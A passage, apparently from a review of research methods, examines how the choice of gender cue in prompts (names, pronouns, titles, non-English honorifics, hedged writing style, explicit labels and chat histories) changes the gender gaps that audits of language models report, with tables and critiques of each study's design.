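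This weakens the case against names somewhat. Names can suggest age or class, which is a reason to test for a confound but doesn't prove that one affected the result. However, the test concerned surnames and status, and the applicants' profiles included explicit evidence on four criteria. A request for a salary suggestion without such evidence leaves more room for a name's associations to influence the answer. *What's in a Name?*, a 2024 audit of six models by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, found that background information had inconsistent effects on the gaps between names, but that giving the model a number as an anchor effectively removed the gaps. The audit's 40 names signalled race and gender together, and those associated with Black women received the least favourable results.

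One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, also scored applicants lower with a surname than with no name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A baseline without a name therefore differs from the other conditions in lacking both the gender cue and the name. This doesn't affect the gap between women and men, but it could make the model appear to penalise both.

### Names compared with pronouns

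Gershzberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the same hiring audit with names and with pronouns. In one version, they put 25 popular men's names and 25 popular women's names on 120 real résumés. In the other, they used 25 fairly gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Leslie, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The models, mostly from 2023 and early 2024, had to give a hiring decision, a qualification rating from 1 to 10 and a proposed salary.

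Averaged over all models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with identical résumés to get the job. But most models proposed lower pay for women, whether first names or pronouns signaled gender. Gemini and GPT-4 were exceptions, though Gerszberg and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with pronouns.

The two cues gave less consistent results on which models showed a statistically significant difference. This table gives the p-values for the basic prompt. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

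| Model | Hiring, names | Hiring, pronouns | Pay, names | Pay, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.06 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.13 | 0.047 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 2 13B | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 1.0 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Names and pronouns led to the same conclusion in three of the six models for hiring, and also in three for pay. The pay difference was significant in five models with pronouns but only two with names. Gerszberg and colleagues also report that the pay differences for Llama 2 7B and Mistral were about twice as large with pronouns as with names.

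Counting verdicts exaggerates the disagreement, as it did with the reworded RoBERTa templates, because some results, such as GPT-3.5's 0.06 for pay, are close to the threshold. The pay test also responds to any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread. The hiring results for pronouns give only one p-value per model, which doesn't show which pronouns differ, so a reaction to "they/them" could explain a significant result. A better comparison would estimate the gap between women and men under each cue and test whether the two gaps differ.

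The two versions also used names from different generations. The gendered names were the most popular of the 2000s, such as Jacob and Emily. Gerszberg and colleagues took the neutral names from records going back to 1910, which gave them Johnnie, Marion, Francis and Ollie. The difference between the cues could therefore be partly due to the applicants' apparent ages.

Some of the supposedly neutral names also leaned male or female. The selection rule allowed a name to be up to 75% male or female. In Social Security Administration counts of babies born in the 1950s, Lynn was 83% female and Leslie 67%. "Lynn (he/him)" combines a mostly female name with male pronouns, so it may confuse the model or suggest that the applicant is transgender.

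In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) signalled gender with names and pronouns together and then with pronouns alone. They wrote six profiles of employees, some likeable and some not, and asked 14 models to rate how socially drawn they would be to each person on a seven-point scale. They then swapped each person's gender, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes and "he" became "she". The original profiles averaged 4.22 and the swapped ones 4.21. The swap also made no significant difference when 198 people rated the same profiles.

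This comparison can't show that the models treated women and men alike, because three of the six profiles described women before the swap and three did after it. Suppose the models rated every profile 0.5 points higher when it described a woman. Both averages would rise by 0.25, and the difference between them would still be zero. To measure any difference in treatment, Mahmud and colleagues would have to compare the female versions of all six profiles with the male versions. The order of the six profiles hardly changed after the swap, so a very large gender effect is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

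The pronoun test doesn't have this problem. A profile of "Alex Wilson" averaged 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", with no significant differences. But the test used only one profile, of someone with both good and bad qualities. Neither test found an effect, but only the pronoun test measured a gap between women and men, so the results don't show that names and pronouns are interchangeable.

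### What a stated pronoun brings with it

Putting "(she/her)" after a name also tells the reader that the applicant chose to state pronouns. Many applicants don't, and the choice may suggest something about a person's age, politics or workplace, or that the person is transgender. In an audit where every applicant has stated pronouns, this affects both sides of the comparison:

*measured gap = gender effect + (effect of stating "she/her" − effect of stating "he/him")*

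If stating pronouns has the same effect for women and men, the term in brackets is zero. If a model treats the statement as more unusual from a man, for example, the term will add to the gap or hide part of it. Gerszberg and colleagues did not test the neutral names without pronouns, so their results can't show whether stating pronouns changed the models' decisions. Comparing a strongly gendered name with and without matching pronouns, such as "Emily" and "Emily (she/her)", would come closer to isolating that effect, because the pronouns add little information about gender. Using pronouns in ordinary sentences, such as "She is good at reading people", avoids the problem.

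"They" is harder to interpret because it has several meanings. In "The applicant said they could start on Monday", the writer may simply not know the applicant's gender. After a name, "(they/them)" usually indicates that a person is non-binary or prefers not to be called "he" or "she". In a longer description, a model may interpret "they" as plural and misidentify the person described. An auditor who treats these uses as one neutral condition would combine an unknown gender, a non-binary person and a possible misreading.

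The hiring results for "they/them" applicants were mixed. The models generally gave these applicants the highest ratings for qualifications but showed no consistent preference when hiring. On pay, Llama 2 7B and Mistral favored men over them, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B did the opposite. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood the pronouns. Mahmud and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which language models handled gender-neutral pronouns less well than "he" and "she". Newer models may do better. A manipulation check that asks the model who "they" refers to would test its understanding.

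### A surname is not a neutral cue

An auditor who wants to leave gender open could use only a surname, such as "Smith". English surnames don't indicate gender, but people tend to read them as male. In *Biased inferences about gender from names* (Gardner and Brown-Schmidt, 2024), 457 Americans completed short texts such as "Smith woke up early to walk the dog. After making coffee". Some saw a surname, others a first name or a full name. The first names ranged from masculine through ambiguous to feminine.

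| Name in the text | "He" | "She" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name (Jordan) | 1,572 (49%) | 1,395 (44%) | 225 (7%) |
| Full name (Jordan Smith) | 1,514 (48%) | 1,535 (48%) | 131 (4%) |
| Surname (Smith) | 2,616 (82%) | 251 (8%) | 325 (10%) |

When a person was introduced by surname alone, participants wrote "he" more than ten times as often as "she". Some participants might have used "he" for a person of unknown gender, as older grammar books recommended, so Gardner and Brown-Schmidt asked directly about the person's gender in a further experiment. Participants still tended to say that someone introduced by surname was male.

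They had also expected that adding a surname to a first name would make people read the person as male more often, because English speakers refer to men by surname more often than they do women. But the share of "she" was, if anything, slightly higher with full names. In this kind of audit, a full name would be safer than a surname alone.

The experiment tested people, so researchers have to check separately whether a given model also treats "Smith" as a man. If it does, an audit that uses a surname as its baseline would compare women with probable men. Using only a surname may also make a person seem more important. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt describe earlier research in which people judged scientists more eminent and more deserving of awards when a text used only their surnames than when it used gender-neutral full names.

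## Honorifics, politeness and register

People tend to read a surname alone as male. An auditor can prevent this by adding a title, since "Ms. Smith" is clearly a woman. But a title also conveys marital status, age or rank, and makes the text more formal. In some languages, verb forms show how much respect the writer has for the person described. English has no such forms, but writers can sound more deferential by adding phrases like "maybe" or "don't you think?"

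### What titles convey besides gender

"Mr." does not indicate a man's marital status, whereas "Mrs." normally means a woman is married, and "Miss" that she is unmarried and often young. Feminists promoted "Ms." as an equivalent of "Mr." for all women, but many people never understood it that way. Fuller (2005), in *The Uses and Meanings of the Female Title "Ms."*, asked 291 students and 74 faculty members at Southern Illinois University what the titles meant to them. Among the faculty, 82.4% considered "Ms." neutral, compared with 21% of the students. The students more often thought it meant a woman was unmarried (42.2%) or past a certain age (30.5%), and 16.5% thought it meant she was divorced or separated.

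People may read something into a woman's title that she doesn't intend. Cutter's *MISS MS MRS and MR* summarizes a 2003 study by Lawton and colleagues in which only about 28% of women said they chose "Ms." because they were single. Language models learn from writers who use and interpret titles differently, so an auditor can't assume that "Ms." is neutral for a model.

"Mx." avoids both "Mr." and "Ms.", but it is rare enough to suggest that the person made a deliberate choice about gender. Like "(they/them)" after a name, it is a poor neutral baseline.

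"Dr." and "Prof." indicate rank but not gender, and rank affects models' responses. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose which of several academics should receive a resource. Gemma chose a tenured professor in 59.1% of decisions about paywalled articles. The favored rank differed substantially between models, and in smaller ones it also depended on the order of the options. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that how much models defer to an endorsement varies with the endorser's expertise. If an auditor compares "Dr. Smith" with "Mrs. Smith", the effect of rank could easily exceed that of gender.

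### Why "Mr." against "Mrs." is not a clean contrast

An experiment on people shows how much the choice of title can matter. Wright (2013), in *Instructors' Address Forms Influence Course Ratings*, asked 70 American students to rate courses on a nine-point scale from short descriptions. The instructor was always J. R. Erwin, with one of six titles or none. These are the gaps between each woman's title and "Mr.":

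| Question | Ms. − Mr. | Mrs. − Mr. | Miss − Mr. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable? | −1.4 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Intellectually stimulating? | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Interested in taking it? | +1.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

On the last question, students preferred the woman if she was "Ms." and the man if she was "Mrs." or "Miss". The gap between "Mrs." and "Mr." combines two differences:

*Mrs. − Mr. = (Ms. − Mr.) + (Mrs. − Ms.)*

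For interest in the course, this is −0.7 = 1.0 − 1.7. The second difference compares two titles for women, so gender can't explain it. Wright pooled the three women's titles and found almost no gender gap in interest (5.9 for women and 6.1 for men) because gaps in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

Each title's average comes from only ten ratings, so the gaps between titles are imprecise. The three titles for women differed significantly from one another only on interest in the course. Still, "J. R. Erwin" with no title scored higher than "Mr.", "Ms.", "Mrs." or "Miss" on every question. Several students told Wright that "Mrs." and "Miss" looked awkward on a college syllabus, and "Mr." may have suggested that the instructor had no doctorate. A title that is unusual in its setting can affect the result even if it conveys little about the person.

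Some pairs come closer to changing only gender:

| Pair | What differs besides gender |
|---|---|
| Mr. Smith / Mrs. Smith | Marital status, and often age |
| Mr. Smith / Miss Smith | Marital status, and usually age |
| Mr. Smith / Ms. Smith | Nothing for some readers, marital status or age for others |
| Dr. John Smith / Dr. Mary Smith | Whatever the first names suggest |
| Dr. Smith … he / Dr. Smith … she | Very little |

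The last pair gives the cleanest comparison, but its result applies only to people with that rank. A model could treat male and female doctors alike and still treat other men and women differently. An auditor who needs to use "Mrs." can at least state in the prompt that the man is married too.

### Titles in rewritten texts

In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve a person's gender, or the lack of one, when they rewrite a text. They had 100 native English speakers write 640 short texts, each about a person identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a kinship term such as "wife". The texts referred to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or used no pronoun. Kotek and colleagues left out contradictory combinations such as "mom" with "he". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier.

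Kotek and colleagues counted an error when a model added a gendered pronoun that the original lacked or changed the person's gender. The error rate was below 5% for all four kinds of noun when the original used "he" or "she", but errors were common when it used "they" or no pronoun. In those cases, the models tended to follow stereotypes, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, and they used "he" more often than "she" for neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker".

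Titles and kinship terms produced more errors than names and occupations, and nouns for women produced slightly more than nouns for men. In a blog post, Kotek suggests that developers may have concentrated on occupations because most bias benchmarks use them. Kotek also notes that titles and kinship terms may be more strongly gendered.

The scoring rule makes the second explanation important. In one text, "Mrs. Thompson" has finished the plans and "they've been on top of everything". GPT-4o wrote "she", which counted as misgendering. "She" would have counted as an error even if the text had used no pronoun, although most readers would think "Mrs." justified it. The high error rate for titles therefore partly reflects how clearly titles indicate gender. The errors for occupations are easier to interpret, because nothing in "the social worker was here earlier" justifies "she".

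Neutral titles are also hard to find. In their word lists, Kotek and colleagues class "Dr." and "Prof." as neutral, but "doctor" and "professor" as stereotypically male occupations, so a model might well treat "Dr. Smith" as a man.

Both models are from 2025 or earlier, and two prompts are a small sample of the ways people ask for rewrites. The journalism prompt also encouraged the models to describe people and to use pronouns in reported speech, which gave them more chances to introduce a gender. Kotek is confident that more models and prompts would give the same results, but nobody has yet shown this with ProText.

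### Japanese and Korean verb forms

Japanese and Korean speakers choose verb forms to show politeness or formality, and they can add honorific forms to show respect for the person they are talking about. Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, tested how these forms affect which pronoun a model favors. They used ten popular models of the older BERT type for each language, with the template "[blank] said '(I) will [verb]'". The form of the quoted verb shows how the person speaks, and the form of "said" shows how the narrator speaks about that person. They scored each sentence by log P(she) − log P(he), the same kind of log ratio that the GPT-3 researchers used.

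On average, the models leaned toward "he" at every level of politeness. The lean was weakest when the narrator used informal polite forms. In Korean, it was strongest when the narrator used honorifics, which were the largest predictor of "he". In Japanese, rough speech by the narrator had the strongest association with "he", and honorifics had no comparable effect.

The results for the quoted verb are harder to interpret because people don't normally use honorific forms about their own actions. These forms had the strongest association with "he" in both languages, but the models may have treated "(I) will study" in an honorific form as a statement about someone else, or as a mistake.

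Steinborn and colleagues also tested a program that detects cyberbullying in Japanese tweets. They added a note to each tweet saying that someone had said it to "him" or "her", and varied the politeness of the verb. With five of the six verb forms, the program's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.20 for both genders. With the sixth, an honorific, it was 0.99 for "him" and 0.20 for "her". An audit using only one verb form would therefore have found either no gender gap or a gap of 0.79, depending on the form. The 0.99 is somewhat suspect, because the program scored only 0.40 on the original tweets and the added note contained no information about whether a tweet was abusive.

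### Hindi and Bengali honorifics

Hindi and Bengali writers have to choose between honorific and plain forms whenever they refer to someone in the third person. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi with the honorific and *vaha chikitsak hai* without it. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined these choices in 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, mostly using GPT-4o to label them. Honorifics appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. The published ratios imply that Hindi articles used them for about 82% of men and 68% of women, and Bengali articles for about 88% of men and 85% of women.

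Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a person mattered. The differences between their coefficients imply the following odds of an honorific:

| Comparison | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Famous compared with infamous | 4.7 times | 5.0 times |
| Over 60 compared with under 18 | 4.6 times | 3.1 times |
| From the language's own culture compared with foreign | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
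| Male compared with female | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

A Hindi honorific is therefore a better indicator of a person's reputation and age than of their gender. The Bengali estimates are less certain, because GPT-4o's labels matched native speakers' labels for 85% of the Bengali articles, compared with 93% of the Hindi ones.

A translator who follows the pattern in Wikipedia when translating an English audit into Hindi will use honorifics more often for men than for women, so the translated prompts will differ in how much respect they show as well as in gender. Using the same form for everyone removes that difference, but the plain form may make every applicant seem young or unimportant.

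Mukherjee and colleagues also had six models write about people with the same characteristics. The models did not simply reproduce the patterns in Wikipedia. GPT-4o, for instance, used honorifics in only 56.1% of its Hindi translations about people it could name. Leaving out the name generally made its use of honorifics less sensitive to gender and fame. (In comparing models with Wikipedia, the paper swaps the overall figures for the two languages, so its suggestion that most models overuse honorifics in Bengali needs rechecking.)

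### Hedges, tag questions and names

In English, writing style can be a gender cue, much as dialect can signal race. *StabilityBench* (2026) uses hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" as gender cues, but describes their link with gender as only probabilistic. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether such phrases affect the help that users receive. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. The style associated with women had more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", and the one associated with men was more direct.

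Across four models, the first style tended to produce replies with shorter words and simpler sentences. GPT-4's replies were also less formal, scoring 60.2 compared with 63.1 for emails. Word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

Van Koevering and Field then added "Sign off as [name]" to the requests, using common men's and women's names. The table shows the average length of the replies and the US school grade needed to read them:

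| Style of request and name | Email, words | Email, grade | Job application, words | Job application, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's style, woman's name | 193 | 9.56 | 281 | 13.35 |
| Women's style, man's name | 210 | 9.60 | 287 | 13.21 |
| Men's style, woman's name | 212 | 9.93 | 285 | 13.72 |
| Men's style, man's name | 212 | 9.92 | 283 | 13.73 |

The style changed the reading level by about 0.35 grades for emails and 0.45 for job applications, while the gender of the name changed it by less than 0.1. None of the name effects was statistically significant, but they may not have been zero. In the women's style, for example, emails signed by women were 17 words shorter than those signed by men.

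Simpler writing is not necessarily worse, and many people would prefer a plainer email. In a small check, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of replies. It judged the writer of the reply to the men's style more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11, but called 67 pairs a tie. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that the documents come across differently, though it comes from a single model judging its own output.

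The rewrites are a more serious problem. On a five-point scale of realism, people gave the women's style 3.35 and the men's style 4.33, and only the men's score was almost the same as that of real requests. Some of the difference in replies could therefore be due to odd prompts. The instructions for the women's style also told GPT-4 to use more pronouns, including "she", "her" and "herself", so the style was not always an implicit cue to gender. One rewritten request for a sailing instructor's cover letter contains "her passion for the water", although the original did not indicate gender.

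Some rewrites also changed the request. One turned a student's "help me write an email" into a request for guidance on "how to write an email". In another example, the reply to the prompt in the women's style opened with "I'd be happy to help you" before the draft. If the measurements included such openings, a reply would look less formal even when the email was just as formal.

### Gender bias or a response to register?

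Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, but their results better fit a model that responds to register directly than one that infers the user's gender from it. If a model simplified its reply because hedges led it to infer that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect, but it had almost no effect. They also examined the internal activity of a small Llama model and could identify the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both signals were clearest in the same layer but were largely independent of each other.

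Medical advice is similarly sensitive to tone. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether patients should manage at home, see a doctor or have a test. They then reworded the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the message more hesitant or more colorful. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time on the original cases, but its agreement fell by 10.11 percentage points with colorful wording. Changing the tone affected GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 more than changing the gender did. DeepSeek-R1's agreement fell by more than 12 points with every kind of edit.

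The comparison between tone and gender is not entirely fair, because only two of the four sets of cases had versions with a different tone. The gender swaps also went in both directions, as in the test by Mahmud and colleagues, so they can't show whether women or men received worse advice. A hesitant description of a symptom could also reasonably change a doctor's opinion, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over all the edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0. In earlier work, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had also found models more sensitive than human readers to both gender and style.

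A model that responds only to register can still treat women worse on average if women more often write in the style that gets worse replies. The size of the gap depends on how often they use that style. Van Koevering and Field cite two studies for the claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, but both studies analyzed film dialogue. In two collections of real requests to chatbots, they found hedges in 5.1% and 2.1% of requests.

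Suppose that women hedge in 6.8% of requests and men in 3.4%, and that a single hedge has the full effect of the rewritten style on job applications. The average reply to a woman would then be simpler than the average reply to a man by 0.034 × 0.45, or about 0.015 of a school grade, which is too small to notice. A person of any gender who hedges in every request would get replies that are simpler by the full 0.45 of a grade.

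## Experiments that signal the same gender in several ways

A prompt can signal a user's gender through a name, a pronoun, a title or a style of writing. Audits that use different cues usually also differ in their questions and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether the cue itself changes the result. Testing that requires asking the same models the same questions and varying only the cue. Two large experiments did this in 2026.

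Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested several demographic cues in questions seeking health, salary and legal advice, in a paper since retitled *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. They started with 14,440 questions, each asking for "Yes", "No" or a single number, and added different cues to produce about 14.8 million prompts. They took names from three published lists with 50 first names for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and wrote 23 explicit labels such as "User is a Black male". They also placed real people's earlier conversations, taken from two collections, before the question. They compared people who had started from the same opening message in the Community Alignment Dataset, but matched only the structure of the conversations in PRISM. They used dialect as a cue only for race.

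Three models answered: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### Gender gaps that change with the cue

Tonneau and colleagues express each gender gap as a ratio:

*ratio = average outcome with female cues / average outcome with male cues*

A ratio of 1.02 means that the recommended salary, or the share of "yes" answers, is 2% higher for women. The table gives the lowest and highest ratio that any cue produced, and the number of cues whose conclusion differed from that of the majority:

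| Advice and model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Cues that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5.2 | 0.985 | 1.001 | 1 of 7 |
| Health, Llama | 0.977 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Health, OLMo | 0.994 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal, GPT-5.2 | 0.989 | 1.019 | 1 of 6 |
| Legal, Llama | 0.990 | 1.032 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal, OLMo | 1.003 | 1.046 | 0 of 7 |
| Salary, GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary, Llama | 0.976 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
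| Salary, OLMo | 0.976 | 1.004 | 2 of 7 |

In eight of the nine rows, at least two cues showed gaps in opposite directions, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The exception was OLMo's legal advice, where every ratio was above 1 but the gap ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%.

This test for a reversal requires only one of the two ratios to differ significantly from 1. GPT-5.2's health ratios range from 0.985 to 1.001, so an auditor who used the cue with the highest ratio would probably report no gap rather than a gap in women's favor.

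The gaps are also small. On a salary of $85,000, GPT-5.2's ratios amount to between $85 less and $595 more for women, and Llama's lowest ratio to $2,040 less. The choice of cue affected the recommended salary far more than the gender it signalled. When Tonneau and colleagues reran GPT-5.2 on a sample of the salary questions, its average recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across eight conditions, including the dialect and no cue. That $11,900 spread is about 20 times the model's largest gender gap.

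To count disagreements, Tonneau and colleagues sorted the results by whether the model favored women, favored men or treated them alike. For gender, 14 of 62 results (22.6%) differed from the conclusion that most cues supported, compared with 32.4% for race. None of the 14 came from a name list, so about 40% of the results from chat histories and labels disagreed with the majority.

These results don't establish that names are the most accurate cue, because three of the seven cues were name lists. When the lists agree, the other four cues can outvote them only if all four agree with each other. Tonneau and colleagues also tried a reference that gives more weight to precise estimates, and the rate stayed at 22.6%. But names probably dominate that reference too, since each name list contributed almost nine times as many prompts as the labels did.

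Tonneau and colleagues caution that their gender results come from prompts associated with Black and White people and may partly reflect race. Opposite gender gaps among Black and White users could cancel out in the average. The results also don't cover Asian or Hispanic users, or anyone who is not male or female.

### What a correlation between cues can hide

The study's headline figures concern race, and they compare shifts from the no-cue baseline instead of gaps between groups. For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated:

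*shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it*

They then correlated the shifts from two cues across all the questions of one type. A correlation near 1 means that the questions on which one cue raises the answer most are also those on which the other does. These are the average correlations for race:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two name lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, two collections of chat histories | 0.92 |
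| Same race, name and label | 0.84 |
| Same race, chat history and another type of cue | 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and another type of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

Averaged over all pairs of different cue types, the correlation for users of the same race was only 0.66. The correlation was therefore higher between Black and White users with the same cue than between two Black users with different cues. Campbell and Fiske used the activity wheel to warn about this pattern. Tonneau and colleagues describe the results for gender as qualitatively similar.

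A correlation ignores constant differences, however, so it can't show whether two cues produce the same gap. Suppose that three salary questions gave these shifts:

| Cue | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | +$1,000 | −$2,000 | +$4,000 |
| Man's name | +$1,500 | −$1,500 | +$4,500 |
| Label "female" | +$1,000 | −$2,000 | +$4,000 |
| Label "male" | +$500 | −$2,500 | +$3,500 |

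Every row rises and falls by the same amounts, so any two rows have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet the model offers women $500 less than men when gender is signaled by names, and $500 more when it is signaled by labels. Two cues can therefore be highly correlated even when their gender gaps are opposite, and results for women and men can be highly correlated even when the model treats them unequally.

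Random variation in the baseline can also raise the correlations. GPT-5.2 answered each question without a cue only once, whereas its answers with names are averages over dozens of names. If it would answer "yes" to a legal question 70% of the time under any condition, but happened to answer "no" in its single baseline run, every cue would appear to raise the share of "yes" answers by about 70 percentage points. Even cues with no effect would then have strongly correlated shifts. The size of this contribution depends on how often the model's answer changes between runs. The gender gaps are unaffected because the baseline cancels out of them.

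Names and labels may agree partly because both appeared in a line presented as the model's memory of the user. If any such line changes the answers, names and labels will produce similar shifts even if the model ignores what the line says. The dialect prompts had no memory line, which could be one reason they agreed least with the others. All 23 labels mention race or gender, so the experiment has no neutral memory line (such as "User prefers short answers") to measure this effect.

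### Cue strength and the features that come with a cue

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons why different cues give different results. Some cues identify the user's group more clearly than others, and each cue also introduces other features of language that affect the answer.

To measure how clearly a cue identifies the group, they showed the models the same prompts and asked them to infer the user's race. The instructions told the models to guess even when the signal was weak. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

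| Cue | Llama | OLMo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat histories (two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Llama took nearly everyone to be White unless the prompt stated otherwise. As signals of race, the names largely failed this manipulation check.

The cues also changed the text in ways that have nothing to do with race. The average question without a cue was 42 words long and had a reading level of about sixth grade. Adding a chat history lengthened it to 182 or 288 words, depending on the collection, and raised the reading level by about five grades. The history also made the tone much more positive and polite, because it included the chatbot's earlier replies. A name or label added only about six words and raised the reading level by between one and two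 grades.

A regression then estimated how much each factor mattered while holding the question constant:

*answer = effect of inferred race + effect of cued race + effect of reading level + effect of the question*

In Llama's health advice, the share of "yes" answers was 5.0 percentage points higher when the model inferred that the user was Black, but only 0.4 points higher when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. Each additional grade of reading level lowered the share by 1.25 points, so a history that raises the reading level by five grades would lower it by about 6 points.

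The results vary more across models than this example suggests. Inferred race had a larger estimated effect than cued race in seven of the nine combinations of model and advice type, but not in GPT-5.2's health and legal advice, where inferred race had no detectable effect. In Llama's legal advice, the effect of inferred race fell from 4.1 points to 0.4 when Tonneau and colleagues also controlled for features such as length, sentence structure and politeness. A higher reading level made Llama less likely to answer "yes" to health questions, but made the other two models more likely to. Because reading level depends heavily on the type of cue, its coefficient may reflect something else about chat histories, such as their length or subject.

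This evidence doesn't cover gender, because Tonneau and colleagues didn't ask the models to infer the user's gender and left it out of their regressions. The results for names could be quite different for gender, because Llama 3.1 8B recognised few of the Black-associated names but, in the forced-choice test by An and colleagues, guessed the gender of first names well.

Reading level also explains shifts from the baseline better than it explains gender gaps. A chat history raises the reading level by several grades for both women and men, so reading level could create a gap only if the women's conversations were harder or easier to read than the men's, or if reading level affected the model's answers to women and men differently.

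### Labels produce gaps that names don't

Models read gender from names fairly well, so if a cue's strength determined how a model treats women and men, names should produce gender gaps almost as large as labels do. The other large experiment, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), can be used to check this. It compared six cues and collected 10.5 million responses from seven models dating from 2024 or early 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini.

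The researchers put a name or an explicit label either in the user's message ("I am female") or in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation ("The user is female"). The other two cues were chat histories, one set written by real people and one with a language model playing the user. The eight tasks included advice on salaries, medical care, law and government benefits, as well as posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute.

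The cues again seemed to agree, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96, but these figures largely reflect differences between the questions, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves rather than their shifts from a baseline. The correlations for salaries were above 0.98, as expected when some jobs pay far more than others regardless of the cue.

In comparisons between groups, however, labels in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute (gender, age or ethnicity), real chat histories in nine, and names in the system prompt in one. Another cue produced exactly the same significant differences as real histories in only two of those nine combinations.

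These are the gender gaps (women minus men) on five tasks, averaged over the seven models. The gaps are in percentage points, except for salaries:

| Cue | Reddit disputes | Benefits | Legal | Medical | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, user's message | −3.0 | +2.4 | +2.3 | −0.7 | −$835 |
| Label, system prompt | −1.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −$772 |
| Name, user's message | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −$243 |
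| Name, system prompt | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −$56 |
| Real chat history | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −$43 |
| Model-written history | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −$29 |

Five of these gaps are statistically significant: both label results for Reddit disputes, the label in the user's message for benefits and legal advice, and the model-written history for benefits. The models told women more often than men that they could receive benefits when the label was in the user's message, but less often when the signal was a model-written history. An auditor could therefore report a significant gap in either direction on the same questions, depending on which signal the audit used.

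Names produced no significant gender gap on any of the eight tasks, although the models probably recognised the names' gender. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an explicit statement of gender as a request for a personalised answer. People seldom begin a question about a debt collector with "I am female" unless they think it matters, whereas "My name is Emily" is an ordinary introduction. If this explanation is right, a label measures how a model responds to someone who brings up their gender, which is only part of how it treats women and men. Van Koevering and Field also found that the name at the end of a request made almost no difference to the reply.

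The nonsignificant salary results are only weak evidence against a gender gap. The $835 gap with labels is larger than some gaps reported as significant in other studies, but the test compared all the answers for women with all those for men instead of pairing them by question. It therefore treated the large pay differences between jobs as random variation, which can hide a consistent gap. Testing the difference between the two salaries for each question would be more sensitive.

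Some of the significant results could also come from a few unusual prompts. Each gender had only five names and five conversations of each type. Weeber and colleagues matched the conversations by the user's age and ethnicity but not by subject. If one of the five women had discussed unemployment, that conversation alone might have affected the advice on benefits.

For Reddit disputes, the score is the share of answers that agree with the forum's verdict. A gap of −3.0 means the models agreed with the forum less often when the user was a woman, but it doesn't show whether they blamed women more or less than men.

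### Non-binary users and unisex names

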